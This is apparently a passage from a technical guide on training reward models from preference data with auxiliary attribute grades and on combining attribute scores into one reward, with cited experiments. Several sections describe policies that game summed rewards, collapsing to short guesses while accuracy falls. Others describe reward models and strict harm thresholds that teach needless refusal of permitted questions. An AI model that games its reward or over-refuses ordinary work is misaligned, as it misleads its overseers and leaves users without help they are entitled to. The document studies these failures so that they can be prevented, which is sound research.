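Apple's four targets are a reasonable starting point. If annotators used all four levels equally often, the targets would imply that, on average, 20% of people disagree with a given choice. That is at the low end of the 20–30% disagreement in Apple's 2025 report, so the targets are about right or slightly too confident.

Measuring agreement at each level is better. A developer can show a random sample of pairs from each level to new annotators who can't see the original choice, and count how often they choose the same response. The samples need to be large because Apple's targets are only ten percentage points apart. With 200 pairs per level, the uncertainty is about six points either way, and reducing it to three points takes about 900 pairs per level.

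The measured share is the right target if the model learns about each pair separately. If the dataset has many similar pairs, the model is also trained on the choices of people who disagreed, so a soft label counts the disagreement twice. Suppose 85% of people prefer one kind of answer, and everyone marks their choice "better", which has a target of 0.85. The average target is then 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and the score gap converges to 1.07 instead of the 1.73 that matches 85%. The target should therefore be higher than the measured share when the dataset has many similar pairs.

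Held-out pairs can show which value works best. Among pairs where the model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, that response should win about 80% of the time. If it wins more often, the targets are too low. When all the gaps are too small by the same factor, the ranking of responses stays the same, and a developer can compensate with a smaller drift penalty in policy training. Errors that differ between preference levels do more harm because they change which pairs influence the model most.

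The best loss also depends on which pairs have any length bias. If the bias mostly affects "negligibly better" pairs, Apple's target of 0.65 reduces their correction at a gap of zero from 0.50 to 0.15. If it extends to "significantly better" pairs, their correction falls only to 0.45, and the scaled loss gives them three times the weight of a slight preference. In that case, the plain loss is safer until the developer has dealt with the bias in the data.

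## Using attribute grades as extra training targets

A loss based on the choice and the preference level leaves out the eight attribute grades in each record. Apple uses these grades as extra training targets, so the reward model learns to predict how the annotator graded each response while it learns to score responses.

### One embedding, five heads

Apple's reward model processes each response in four steps:

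1. A language model without its word-predicting layer reads the prompt and the response.
2. It produces a list of numbers for every token. Apple keeps the list for the last real token, skipping any filler added to make texts equally long. This list is called the embedding, and it can reflect the whole text because the last token comes after everything else.
3. A linear head multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the preference score.
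4. Four small neural networks, the attribute heads, read the same embedding. Each outputs three probabilities, for example for a major truthfulness issue, a minor one and none.

The loss for one attribute head on one response is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the annotator's grade. Four grades for each of two responses make eight such terms:

total loss = ranking loss + λ × (sum of the eight grade terms)

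The ranking loss is Apple's soft-label loss, and λ sets how much the grades count. Apple calls the second part regularisation, a general name for additions to a loss that help a model do well on new data. Predicting the grades is meant to produce an embedding that captures human preferences better.

In the record about why the sky is blue, the rejected answer broke the two-sentence limit. Suppose that, partway through training, the heads give these probabilities to the annotator's grades:

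| Attribute | Chosen: probability | Chosen: loss | Rejected: probability | Rejected: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Verbosity | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Truthfulness | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The eight terms add up to about 3.1. With λ = 0.1, they add 0.31 to the soft-label loss, which was 0.49 for this record at a gap of 0.8. About half of the grade loss comes from the rejected answer's "major issue" grade for instruction-following, to which the head assigned a probability of only 20%. Training updates both that head and the network beneath it, so the embedding comes to represent the broken limit more clearly, and the preference head can then use this information.

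The attribute heads have no direct role after the reward model is trained. Apple trains the policy on the preference score minus the drift penalty, although a developer could also add the heads' predictions to the reward.

### How much the grades weigh

An untrained head gives each of the three grades a probability of about one third, so its loss is ln 3, or 1.10. The eight terms sum to 8.79. The ranking loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the preference level. With λ = 1, the grade terms would make up 93% of the total loss at the start of training. The two parts would start equal at λ = 0.08.

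Much of the initial grade loss disappears before the heads learn anything about individual responses. Suppose the three grades occur in the proportions 70:20:10 for instruction-following and for verbosity, 80:12:8 for truthfulness and 98:1.5:0.5 for harmlessness. A model that outputs these proportions for every response has a grade loss of 4.70, still nearly seven times the initial ranking loss.

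The size of a loss is only a rough guide to its influence, because the shared network changes according to the gradient, which measures how strongly and in which direction each part of the loss changes the embedding. A developer can compute the two gradients separately on a few hundred records. If the gradient from the grades is ten times as large as the other, the network is mostly learning to predict grades and may neglect qualities that no grade covers, such as originality. If λ is tiny, the grades barely change the embedding.

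Apple does not publish its λ. Its formula sums the eight grade terms, so a program that averages them needs a λ eight times as large for the same effect, for example 0.64 instead of 0.08.

### Choosing the weight

A developer can tune λ on held-out pairs:

1. Split the records into training, tuning and test sets, keeping all records with the same prompt in one set.
2. Train models with λ = 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 on the same data, with at least three random seeds for each value.
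3. Count how often each model gives the chosen response in a tuning pair the higher preference score. Total losses are not comparable, because a larger λ raises the total even when the predictions are identical.
4. Repeat the count for pairs in which the shorter response won and for pairs with different truthfulness grades. An overall gain can hide a loss on either group.
5. Take the smallest λ that does about as well as the best one, and compare it with λ = 0 on the test set, once.

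Detecting a small gain takes many test pairs. Suppose two models disagree on 200 of 2,000 pairs, and the model trained with grades is right on 115 of them while the other is right on 85. The lead is 30 pairs, or 1.5 percentage points. If the models were equally good, a lead at least this large for either of them would occur about 4% of the time. With 500 pairs and the same proportions, the lead could easily be due to chance. The separate test set matters because the best of five settings will often look better than λ = 0 by chance.

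### What the preference score can gain

The grades influence the preference score only through the embedding. Suppose the embedding contains one number for accuracy, a, and one for length, v:

preference score = w₁a + w₂v

The verbosity head trains the network to represent v clearly, but it does not affect how the preference head weights v. That weight, w₂, appears only in the ranking loss. If annotators tended to choose the longer of two equally accurate answers, a positive w₂ lowers the ranking loss with or without a verbosity head. A clearer v even makes length easier for the preference head to use.

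The truthfulness head can reduce length bias indirectly. A network that judges accuracy poorly may use length as a substitute, and it relies on length less once the embedding represents accuracy well. The invented audit of 1,000 pairs suggests the size of this effect. Being longer added 0.58 to the log-odds of being preferred, but only 0.42 once the regression included the grades for truthfulness and instruction-following. About a quarter of the apparent effect of length therefore came from those two qualities, and better information about them cannot remove the rest.

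Apple's verbosity grade may help with part of that remainder, because it records whether the length suits the prompt. An embedding that separates "too short" from "too verbose" lets the preference head reward suitable length instead of sheer length, but only to the extent that the annotators' choices favored suitable length.

### Why Apple's and NVIDIA's results can both hold

Apple reports that the grades effectively improve the reward model's accuracy, but gives no figures. NVIDIA has published figures that seem to point the other way. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained one 70-billion-parameter model to predict all five HelpSteer2 ratings and another to predict only helpfulness. Their scores on RewardBench were:

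| Ratings predicted | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The five-rating model scored higher only on Chat-Hard, the difficult chat comparisons. To combine its five predictions, the researchers tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept those that worked best on RewardBench itself. This gave the model an advantage, but it still scored lower overall, though a difference of 0.6 points between single scores could be chance.

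Neither model used a ranking loss, so the experiment did not test Apple's method. The five-rating model also computed its score from all its predictions, so a poor prediction of complexity could make the score worse. Apple's method instead discards the attribute predictions and keeps only their effect on the embedding.

The main label is also different, a choice between two responses instead of HelpSteer2's helpfulness rating. Helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly coincide in HelpSteer2, so a model that learns to predict helpfulness has little more to learn from correctness. A choice contains less information than a rating. For example, it doesn't show whether both responses were false, but truthfulness grades do. Extra targets can therefore help more when the main label is a choice.

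NVIDIA's other experiments fit this explanation. A model trained on helpfulness ratings and then on human choices scored 93.7, against 92.7 for one trained on choices alone. When the researchers replaced the human choices in the second stage with choices derived from the ratings, the four category scores averaged 92.9, no better than the helpfulness model before that stage. The gain seems to have come from combining two different human judgements. The order also mattered, since training on choices first and helpfulness second gave only 92.2. Apple's model learns from both kinds of label at once, which none of these experiments tried.

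### Learning from choices and ratings at once

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on both preferences and attribute ratings in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. In their method, SMORM, one network feeds two linear heads, one that outputs a preference score and one that outputs a rating for each attribute. The loss is the plain Bradley-Terry loss plus the squared error of the predicted ratings. Squared error suits 0-to-4 ratings, but not Apple's three verbosity grades, whose best value is in the middle.

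The researchers tested the preference score on RewardBench. They took the choices from a collection called Unified-Feedback and the ratings from UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2:

| Starting model and data | Choices only | Best other method | SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 choices, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 choices, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 choices, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
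| Mistral 7B, 40,000 choices, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 |

SMORM beat training on choices alone by 3.5 to 9.3 points. The best other method was always a version of GRM, which adds a text-generation objective instead of ratings, and SMORM beat it by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. Almost any sensible extra objective may therefore provide much of the benefit.

SMORM was trained on extra responses as well as extra ratings, so some of the gain could come from having more data. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a smaller experiment that used only HelpSteer2 examples already in the preference data. A three-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 65.8 to 69.6. This is the best evidence here for Apple's approach, although the baseline had more room to improve than NVIDIA's far stronger 70-billion-parameter models.

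The method was not very sensitive to the weight on the rating loss. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the preference score did better than one trained on choices alone at every weight except 10, where it did slightly worse. These weights do not carry over to Apple's λ, because squared error and cross-entropy have different scales.

The advantage extended to policies trained with the reward models. The researchers ran reinforcement learning with no drift penalty, which makes reward hacking easy, and tracked quality with a larger reward model. When the prompts resembled the reward model's training data, the policy trained with the choices-only reward model improved and then got worse, while the SMORM policy kept improving. On 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the SMORM policy's answer 75.7% of the time and the other policy's answer 23.8% of the time. The researchers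 told GPT-4o to consider the level of detail, which may have favored longer answers.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why the preference score alone is enough. Under their assumptions, any response satisfies:

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

c and ε are constants, and the main assumption is that the attribute scores, taken together, tend to rise with the preference score. A high preference score then guarantees a minimum average across the attributes. The guarantee is weak if ε is large. It also covers only the average, so a response can meet it with low correctness if its verbosity and complexity are high enough.

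Later work varies the design. *Robometer* (2026) scores videos of robots and is trained to predict preferences together with task progress and success. Its preference head takes both videos as input at once, which raised a measure of ranking quality to 0.655, from 0.325 with a Bradley-Terry loss. That comparison changed only the preference loss, so it doesn't show whether predicting progress and success helped. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces human grades with hidden factors that the model learns. Scores depended less on length, and accuracy rose by 2.0 to 2.7 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the correct answer is concise and the wrong one detailed. Someone must work out afterwards what each factor means, and the researchers used GPT-5 to do this.

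### Does predicting verbosity separate it from quality?

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues argue that using attribute grades as extra training targets helps, because a model that also predicts verbosity can distinguish length from quality. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) also says that training on several attributes separates real helpfulness from length.

Some benchmark results support training on attribute grades. Zhang and colleagues compared nine existing reward models on the hardest part of RM-Bench. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which predicts the five HelpSteer2 attributes, scored highest, at 56.1%. The seven models they class as single-objective scored between 44.0% and 53.0%. But the other multi-attribute model, ArmoRM, scored 50.1%, within the range of the single-objective models. NVIDIA's model is also many times larger than the rest, which could explain its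 lead.

NVIDIA's design separates verbosity from helpfulness in one respect, because verbosity has its own output, which a developer can ignore. When Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 reward model for reinforcement learning, they calculated the reward only from its predictions for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Any length bias in the helpfulness prediction itself depends mainly on the ratings. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings hardly correlate with verbosity, so even a model that never predicts verbosity would learn little tendency to reward it. The strong result for helpfulness alone is consistent with this. Apple's preference score is learned from choices, and if those favour length, adding a verbosity head does not in itself stop the score from favouring it too.

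Results from SMORM's policies support the same conclusion. After training on choices alone, the policy gave answers that scored higher for complexity and verbosity but lower for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training with SMORM's preference score raised all five scores, including verbosity. Joint training seems to have improved quality without removing the tendency towards longer answers. The evidence is partly circular, however, because SMORM's own attribute head produced these scores.

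A verbosity head may not measure length. On the same RM-Bench tests, an ordinary multi-attribute model gave the concise and detailed answers almost the same average verbosity scores, with a normalised difference of 0.05. After joint training, the concise answers scored higher on verbosity by 0.33, which is backwards unless the normalisation reversed the sign. A developer should compare the head's predictions with word counts before relying on them.

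One could test NVIDIA's argument directly by training two models that differ only in whether they have a verbosity head, then measuring how much changing a response's length changes each model's preference score. *RATE* (2024) provides a method for estimating this effect. Comparing the scores of long and short responses would not be enough, since in *RATE* this produced much larger estimates than its own method did.

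### Rare and missing grades

Some grades are so rare that a head can be accurate without ever predicting them. If 98% of responses have no harmlessness issue, a head that always predicts "no issue" is right 98% of the time but never detects one. If 0.5% have a major issue, a dataset of 10,000 pairs (20,000 responses) contains only about 100 examples. With 64 pairs in each training batch, more than half of the batches contain none. HelpSteer2 has the same problem with coherence, where the average rating is 3.64 out of 4, so there are few incoherent responses to learn from.

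Rare grades also have little influence on the embedding. In the proportions assumed earlier, harmlessness contributes less than 5% of the grade loss once the heads have learned how common each grade is. Raising λ would increase the weight on all four attributes equally, so a separate weight for harmlessness makes more sense.

The best remedy for the scarcity of harmful examples is to collect more responses to prompts that tend to produce them. Developers can also give rare grades more weight in the loss. However, weighting each grade by the inverse of its frequency would make one major issue count as much as 196 responses with no issue, so a single labelling mistake could dominate a batch. Taking the square root of the weights reduces the ratio to 14. With either weighting, the head will overestimate how common harm is, so developers need to recalibrate its outputs before treating them as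 probabilities. Overall accuracy is uninformative because a head that never predicts harm would still be right about most responses. More useful measures are the share of harmful responses the head detects and the share of responses it flags that are harmless.

Missing grades are easier to handle because the developer can leave their terms out of the loss and still use the pair for the ranking loss. Filling the gaps with "no issue" would train the heads to grade unchecked answers as truthful and harmless. Averaging the attribute loss over the grades present in each batch, with λ scaled to match, keeps the balance between the two losses steady.

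SMORM can take its choices and ratings from entirely different datasets, so a developer can combine a large set of plain choices with a smaller set of rated responses. With Mistral, adding 40,000 choices raised the attribute head's accuracy on RewardBench's safety tests from 54.3% to 83.6%, even though the ratings came from HelpSteer2, from which NVIDIA had excluded unsafe content.

Missing grades are more of a problem when they follow a pattern. If annotators skip the truthfulness grade whenever a claim is hard to check, the truthfulness head learns mainly from claims that are easy to check, and its confidence about the hard ones is unreliable.

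### Heads that copy the overall choice

An attribute head can also learn to predict overall preference rather than its attribute. This is more likely when graders' overall impression of a response affects their grade for each attribute (the halo effect), or when the attributes are truly correlated, as correctness and helpfulness are in HelpSteer2.

Joint training may make the attribute heads copy the overall preference more. Zhang and colleagues say SMORM's attribute scores improve because the choices gradually push the predictions for helpfulness, correctness and coherence towards the preferred response. With Mistral and HelpSteer2, the average of the attribute predictions improved from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench. But a head that copied the overall preference would also do well on RewardBench, so the improvement does not show that the correctness head measures correctness any better.

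The most useful test of the truthfulness head uses held-out pairs in which the annotator chose the response with the worse truthfulness grade. If the head usually rates the chosen response as more truthful in these pairs, it is predicting the annotator's choice rather than truthfulness. People who did not make the choice should grade the responses for this test, because annotators' grades rarely contradict their own choices.

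A head that fails the test can stay in training if it makes the preference score more accurate on held-out pairs. It may help as a second, noisy measurement of what annotators like. Its predictions should not go into the reward as a separate measure of truthfulness, because that would count the same preference twice.

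## Combining attribute scores into one reward

Apple trains the policy on the preference score and leaves out the attribute predictions. A developer who includes them in the reward has to decide how much weight to give each quality, for example how much extra helpfulness would justify a given risk of harm.

### How a sum lets other qualities pay for harm

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Suppose each attribute's score is the probability that its head gives to the best grade ("just right" for verbosity and "no issue" for the rest). The weights are 0.4 for instruction-following, 0.1 for verbosity, 0.4 for truthfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. A user asks for something dangerous, and the policy writes one answer that complies and one that refuses:

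| | Instruction-following | Verbosity | Truthfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Safe refusal | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The harmful answer gains 0.24 from following the instructions better and 0.02 from its length, while the refusal gains only 0.09 from being harmless. With these weights, harmlessness cannot change the total by more than 0.1, so a lead of just over 0.25 in instruction-following outweighs any amount of harm.

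Raising the weight on harmlessness to 0.25, and shrinking the others in proportion, puts the refusal ahead by 0.70 to 0.69. A slightly more useful harmful answer would win again. A threshold t is firmer:

- if harmlessness is at least t, the reward is the weighted sum;
- if harmlessness is below t, the reward is harmlessness − 1.

Every response that fails now scores below zero, and therefore below every response that passes, but the policy still gets a higher reward for making a harmful response less harmful. With t = 0.5, the harmful answer scores −0.9 and the refusal still scores 0.64.

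A threshold that is too strict rewards needless refusal. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. A good answer scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.85, with the harmlessness score slightly reduced because of the topic. Its weighted sum is 0.885, well above the 0.64 for a refusal. If the developer sets t at 0.9, the good answer fails and scores −0.15, so the policy learns to refuse the question.

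Multiplying the scores also makes it harder for strengths to offset a serious fault. *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, ranked 1,829 candidate responses by several rules. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top quarter under a linear sum, and none of it under a geometric mean or a gated rule. But a geometric mean helps only if harmlessness has enough weight. In the example above, equal weights rank the refusal higher (0.63 to 0.50), but the original weights still rank the harmful answer higher (0.71 to 0.56).

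### Fixed weights in HelpSteer2

To train policies with their HelpSteer2 reward model, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used a fixed sum:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

NVIDIA chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts, so they don't rank the attributes by how much NVIDIA values them. An attribute's influence depends on how much its ratings vary as well as on its weight. Correctness ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27 and coherence ratings 0.65, so with these weights a typical difference in correctness moves the reward about three and a half times as much as a typical difference in coherence. The search for weights is also unstable. For benchmark scoring, it gave helpfulness a weight of 0.65 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.30 in the 340-billion one, although both learned from the same ratings.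 Helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide in this data, so shifting weight from one to the other has little effect.

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the policy's score from 7.96 to 8.13 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%, even though correctness had the largest weight. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

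The sum has no term for harm, so a helpful and correct answer loses no points for being dangerous. The 70-billion-parameter reward model still ranked 92.8% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, perhaps because annotators tend to rate unsafe answers as less helpful.

### Easy rewards crowd out hard ones

A policy can also exploit a summed reward when every attribute score is accurate. Suppose the reward gives one point for correctness and one for brevity. A bare guess is always short and almost never right, so it earns about 1. A long worked solution that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average, so training favours guessing. Cutting the brevity bonus to 0.3 fixes this case, but training still favours guessing on a harder problem that the policy solves only 20% of the time.

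*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports this in mathematics and programming tasks. Lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. The paper's remedy is to give the easy reward only to correct answers. When a four-billion-parameter model was trained on the plain sum of correctness and a brevity bonus, it solved 22% of problems within four attempts. Restricting the bonus to correct answers raised this to 58%, with responses 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

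The total reward can rise while one of its component scores falls, so monitoring only the total can miss the decline. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

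Both studies used rewards that a program can check. Truthfulness heads are noisier, so a rule that gives a length bonus only to answers scored as truthful will sometimes give it to false answers or withhold it from true ones. The rule is still safer than rewarding good length regardless of truthfulness, because a policy can learn to write answers of a suitable length much more easily than it can learn to be accurate.

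### Scoring verbosity as the chance of "just right"

No single weight on the amount of text suits Apple's verbosity grade, whose best value is in the middle, but the verbosity head's probabilities avoid the problem. For the question about why the sky is blue, they might be:

| Answer | Too short | Just right | Too verbose | Average amount (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scattering." | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
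| Two sentences, 45 words | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Three headings, 180 words | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.79 |

A positive weight on the amount favours the 180-word answer, while a negative weight favours the single word. A positive weight on the probability of "just right" favours the two sentences. If the user asked for detail, the same weight would favour a longer answer, provided the head is accurate.

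A developer who considers missing detail worse than padding can subtract an extra penalty for the probability of "too short". The weight on verbosity should still be modest, because the halo effect leads annotators to mark responses they like as "just right", and the preference score already rewards those responses.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Harmlessness matters a great deal when someone asks about explosives and hardly at all when someone asks for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM whose weights change accordingly. It works in four steps:

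1. A linear layer predicts 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, from the embedding of the prompt and response.
2. The model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute.
3. A small gating network reads the prompt alone and outputs weights that are never negative and add up to 1.
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted attributes.

The gating network learned to set the weights from pairwise preferences, using the Bradley-Terry loss, while the rest of the model stayed frozen.

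The verbosity adjustment is necessary because most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so a sum with no negative weights would have risen with it too. The researchers chose the multiple of verbosity to subtract from each attribute so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Suppose the multiple for helpfulness is 0.5. An answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity drops to 0.35, while one with 0.7 and 0.4 drops only to 0.50 and now ranks higher. Because the multiple is the same for every prompt, the adjustment lowers the first answer's score by the same amount whether the extra text was padding or a warning the user needed.

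ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3. The Bradley-Terry model had neither the attribute ratings nor the verbosity adjustment, so it is unclear how much of ArmoRM's gain over it came from the changing weights.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, compared several weightings of the same attribute heads. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict ratings on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and tested it on RewardBench's safety tasks:

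| Weighting of the ten rules | All safety tasks | Should refuse | Should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule chosen at random | 76.4 | 98.4 | 53.6 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 98.4 | 65.3 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 98.0 | 70.4 |
| Gating network | 86.0 | 98.0 | 73.6 |
| Lower weight for rules with widely spread ratings | 88.5 | 98.1 | 72.4 |

The last two columns come from XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The gating network beat equal weights by only half a point overall. The gain might be larger on a wider range of prompts, since all of these tasks concern safety.

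The weighting in the last row is Li and Chen's own method. It gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−entropy/2), where entropy measures how evenly the ratings spread over the scale. On these datasets, rules with high entropy agreed less often with people's choices. The method doesn't require searching for weights on the benchmark. Li and Chen criticise NVIDIA's work for doing this because it risks leaking test data into the weights.

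Entropy is a poor guide to importance, though. A rule that rates every response the same has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't rank anything. With the grade proportions assumed earlier for Apple's attributes, the formula would give harmlessness a weight of 0.31, because 98% of responses have no issue. The safe refusal would then rank first, by 0.73 to 0.63, but the weight would fall if harm became common.

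A prompt-based gate sets the weights before the answer exists, so it gives harmlessness a low weight for an innocent-looking request even if the answer turns out to be dangerous.

### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

It may be hard to train one network to score both helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the harmless half or both. The models trained only on the harmless half largely learned to prefer refusals. They were right on 98.7% of the XSTest prompts that call for refusal but only 5.8% of those that call for an answer.

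The models trained on both halves did not combine the strengths of the helpful-only and harmless-only models. When at least one of these specialists got a test right, the mixed models also got it right 57% of the time for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. This standard is demanding because two specialists that usually disagree will get most pairs right between them. The loss varied by test. On easy chat comparisons, the mixed models scored 88% and the helpful-only models 87%. On one set of questions where the wrong answer looks more polished, the mixed and helpful-only models both scored about 22%, while the harmless-only models scored 65%.

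Tanwar and Atanasova interpret that last result as robustness to deception. The result may have a simpler cause, since the harmless-only models also scored 18% on the easy chat comparisons, far below chance. A model that gave low scores to all elaborate answers would produce both figures. The experiments used GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and larger networks may be better able to learn both goals.

Meta avoided the problem in Llama 2 by training two reward models. The mix of data differed:

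- The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness pairs, plus an equal amount drawn from its safety pairs and public datasets.
- The safety model learned from Meta's safety pairs and Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, with 10% helpfulness data. That 10% helped most on pairs where both responses were safe.

Meta also dropped every pair in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so in every remaining pair with only one safe response, annotators had preferred the safe one.

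Each model outperformed the other on its own subject. The helpfulness model ranked 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. On safety pairs, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was wider, at 94.3% to 89.9%, on safety pairs where annotators had marked one response "significantly better". These results do not show how well a single model trained on all the data would have done.

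Meta combined its safety and helpfulness reward models by using one model's score for each response instead of adding the two. If the prompt was tagged as a safety prompt, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward came from the safety model. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness model. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe responses, so Meta had to rely heavily on the tags to cover the rest.

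The switch can still rank a harmful answer above a refusal. On an untagged prompt, a harmful answer with a safety score of 0.10 gets a reward of 0.10. A refusal gets its helpfulness score as its reward, so if that score is 0.05, it ranks below the harmful answer. Moving all failing responses below zero, as in the threshold rule above, would prevent this.

### Harm as a constraint

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm. Annotators rank each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label each response safe or unsafe. The researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

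The cost model's loss has an extra term that uses the safe and unsafe labels to push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe responses below it. Zero then marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone cannot establish. Apple's harmlessness grades could serve the same purpose.

Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice, the policy learns from:

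reward − λ × cost

Here λ is a multiplier that training adjusts, unrelated to the weight on Apple's grade terms. It rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when the average cost is under it. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0.5, the harmful answer scores 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the refusal scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. If too many such harmful answers raise λ to 1, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 2.5.

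Dai and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way for three rounds. Human evaluators found it more helpful and less harmful than before, and the researchers report that the moving multiplier balanced the two goals better than fixed weights did. Each round also added new labels, and later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

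The researchers first wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. One response with a cost of 3 and three with a cost of −1.5 have an average cost of −0.375, which satisfies a limit of zero. A policy can therefore give an occasional dangerous answer and still meet the limit if enough of its other answers are very safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that address this weakness. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

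### One yes-or-no principle at a time

NVIDIA's more recent approach, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), takes its criteria from written comments on about 40,000 pairs of responses instead of using a fixed list of attributes. A language model turned each comment into principles with a yes-or-no answer, such as "includes inline comments: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers removed principles that a response only partly met, and kept the rest only if all the annotators had raised something similar. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. The majority of three people agreed with the extracted answer in 88.9% of the 126 samples checked.

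The reward model reads a prompt, a response and one principle, and its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". A 90% chance of "yes" gives 2.2. The researchers compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses:

| Reward model | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
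| Principle chosen to suit each test category | 83.6 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| "Accuracy of information" for every test | 81.9 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 70.9 |

The second row has an advantage because the principle indicates what the test is about. Without that hint, most of the lead on JudgeBench, a test of factual and logical correctness, disappears, but the large gain on the hard part of RM-Bench remains. The wrong answer there is the more detailed one, so asking explicitly about accuracy seems to reduce the influence of style.

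A slower version of the model, which reasons before it answers, provided the reward for training a 32-billion-parameter policy, whose score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Each training prompt came with a single principle, so the reward never had to combine several. If the principle for a prompt is clarity, a clear but false answer gets the full reward, and the policy has to learn accuracy from other prompts. A developer who scores several principles at once still has to decide how to weight them.

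### Who decides the weights

Developers can fit the weights to people's overall choices instead of picking them. The regression used earlier to audit a dataset will do this if it takes the heads' predictions as inputs:

log-odds(first response chosen) = w₁ΔI + w₂ΔV + w₃ΔT + w₄ΔH

Each Δ is the difference between the two responses' scores for instruction-following, verbosity, truthfulness or harmlessness. The fitted weights describe how annotators, on average, traded off these attributes under their guidelines. Changing the guidelines, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could shift the weights sharply even if nobody's values changed.

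Fitted weights are least reliable for harm, because harmful responses are rare and few pairs compare a harmful but useful answer with a refusal. It makes more sense to fit weights for the other attributes and set the limit on harm as an explicit policy, tested on both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

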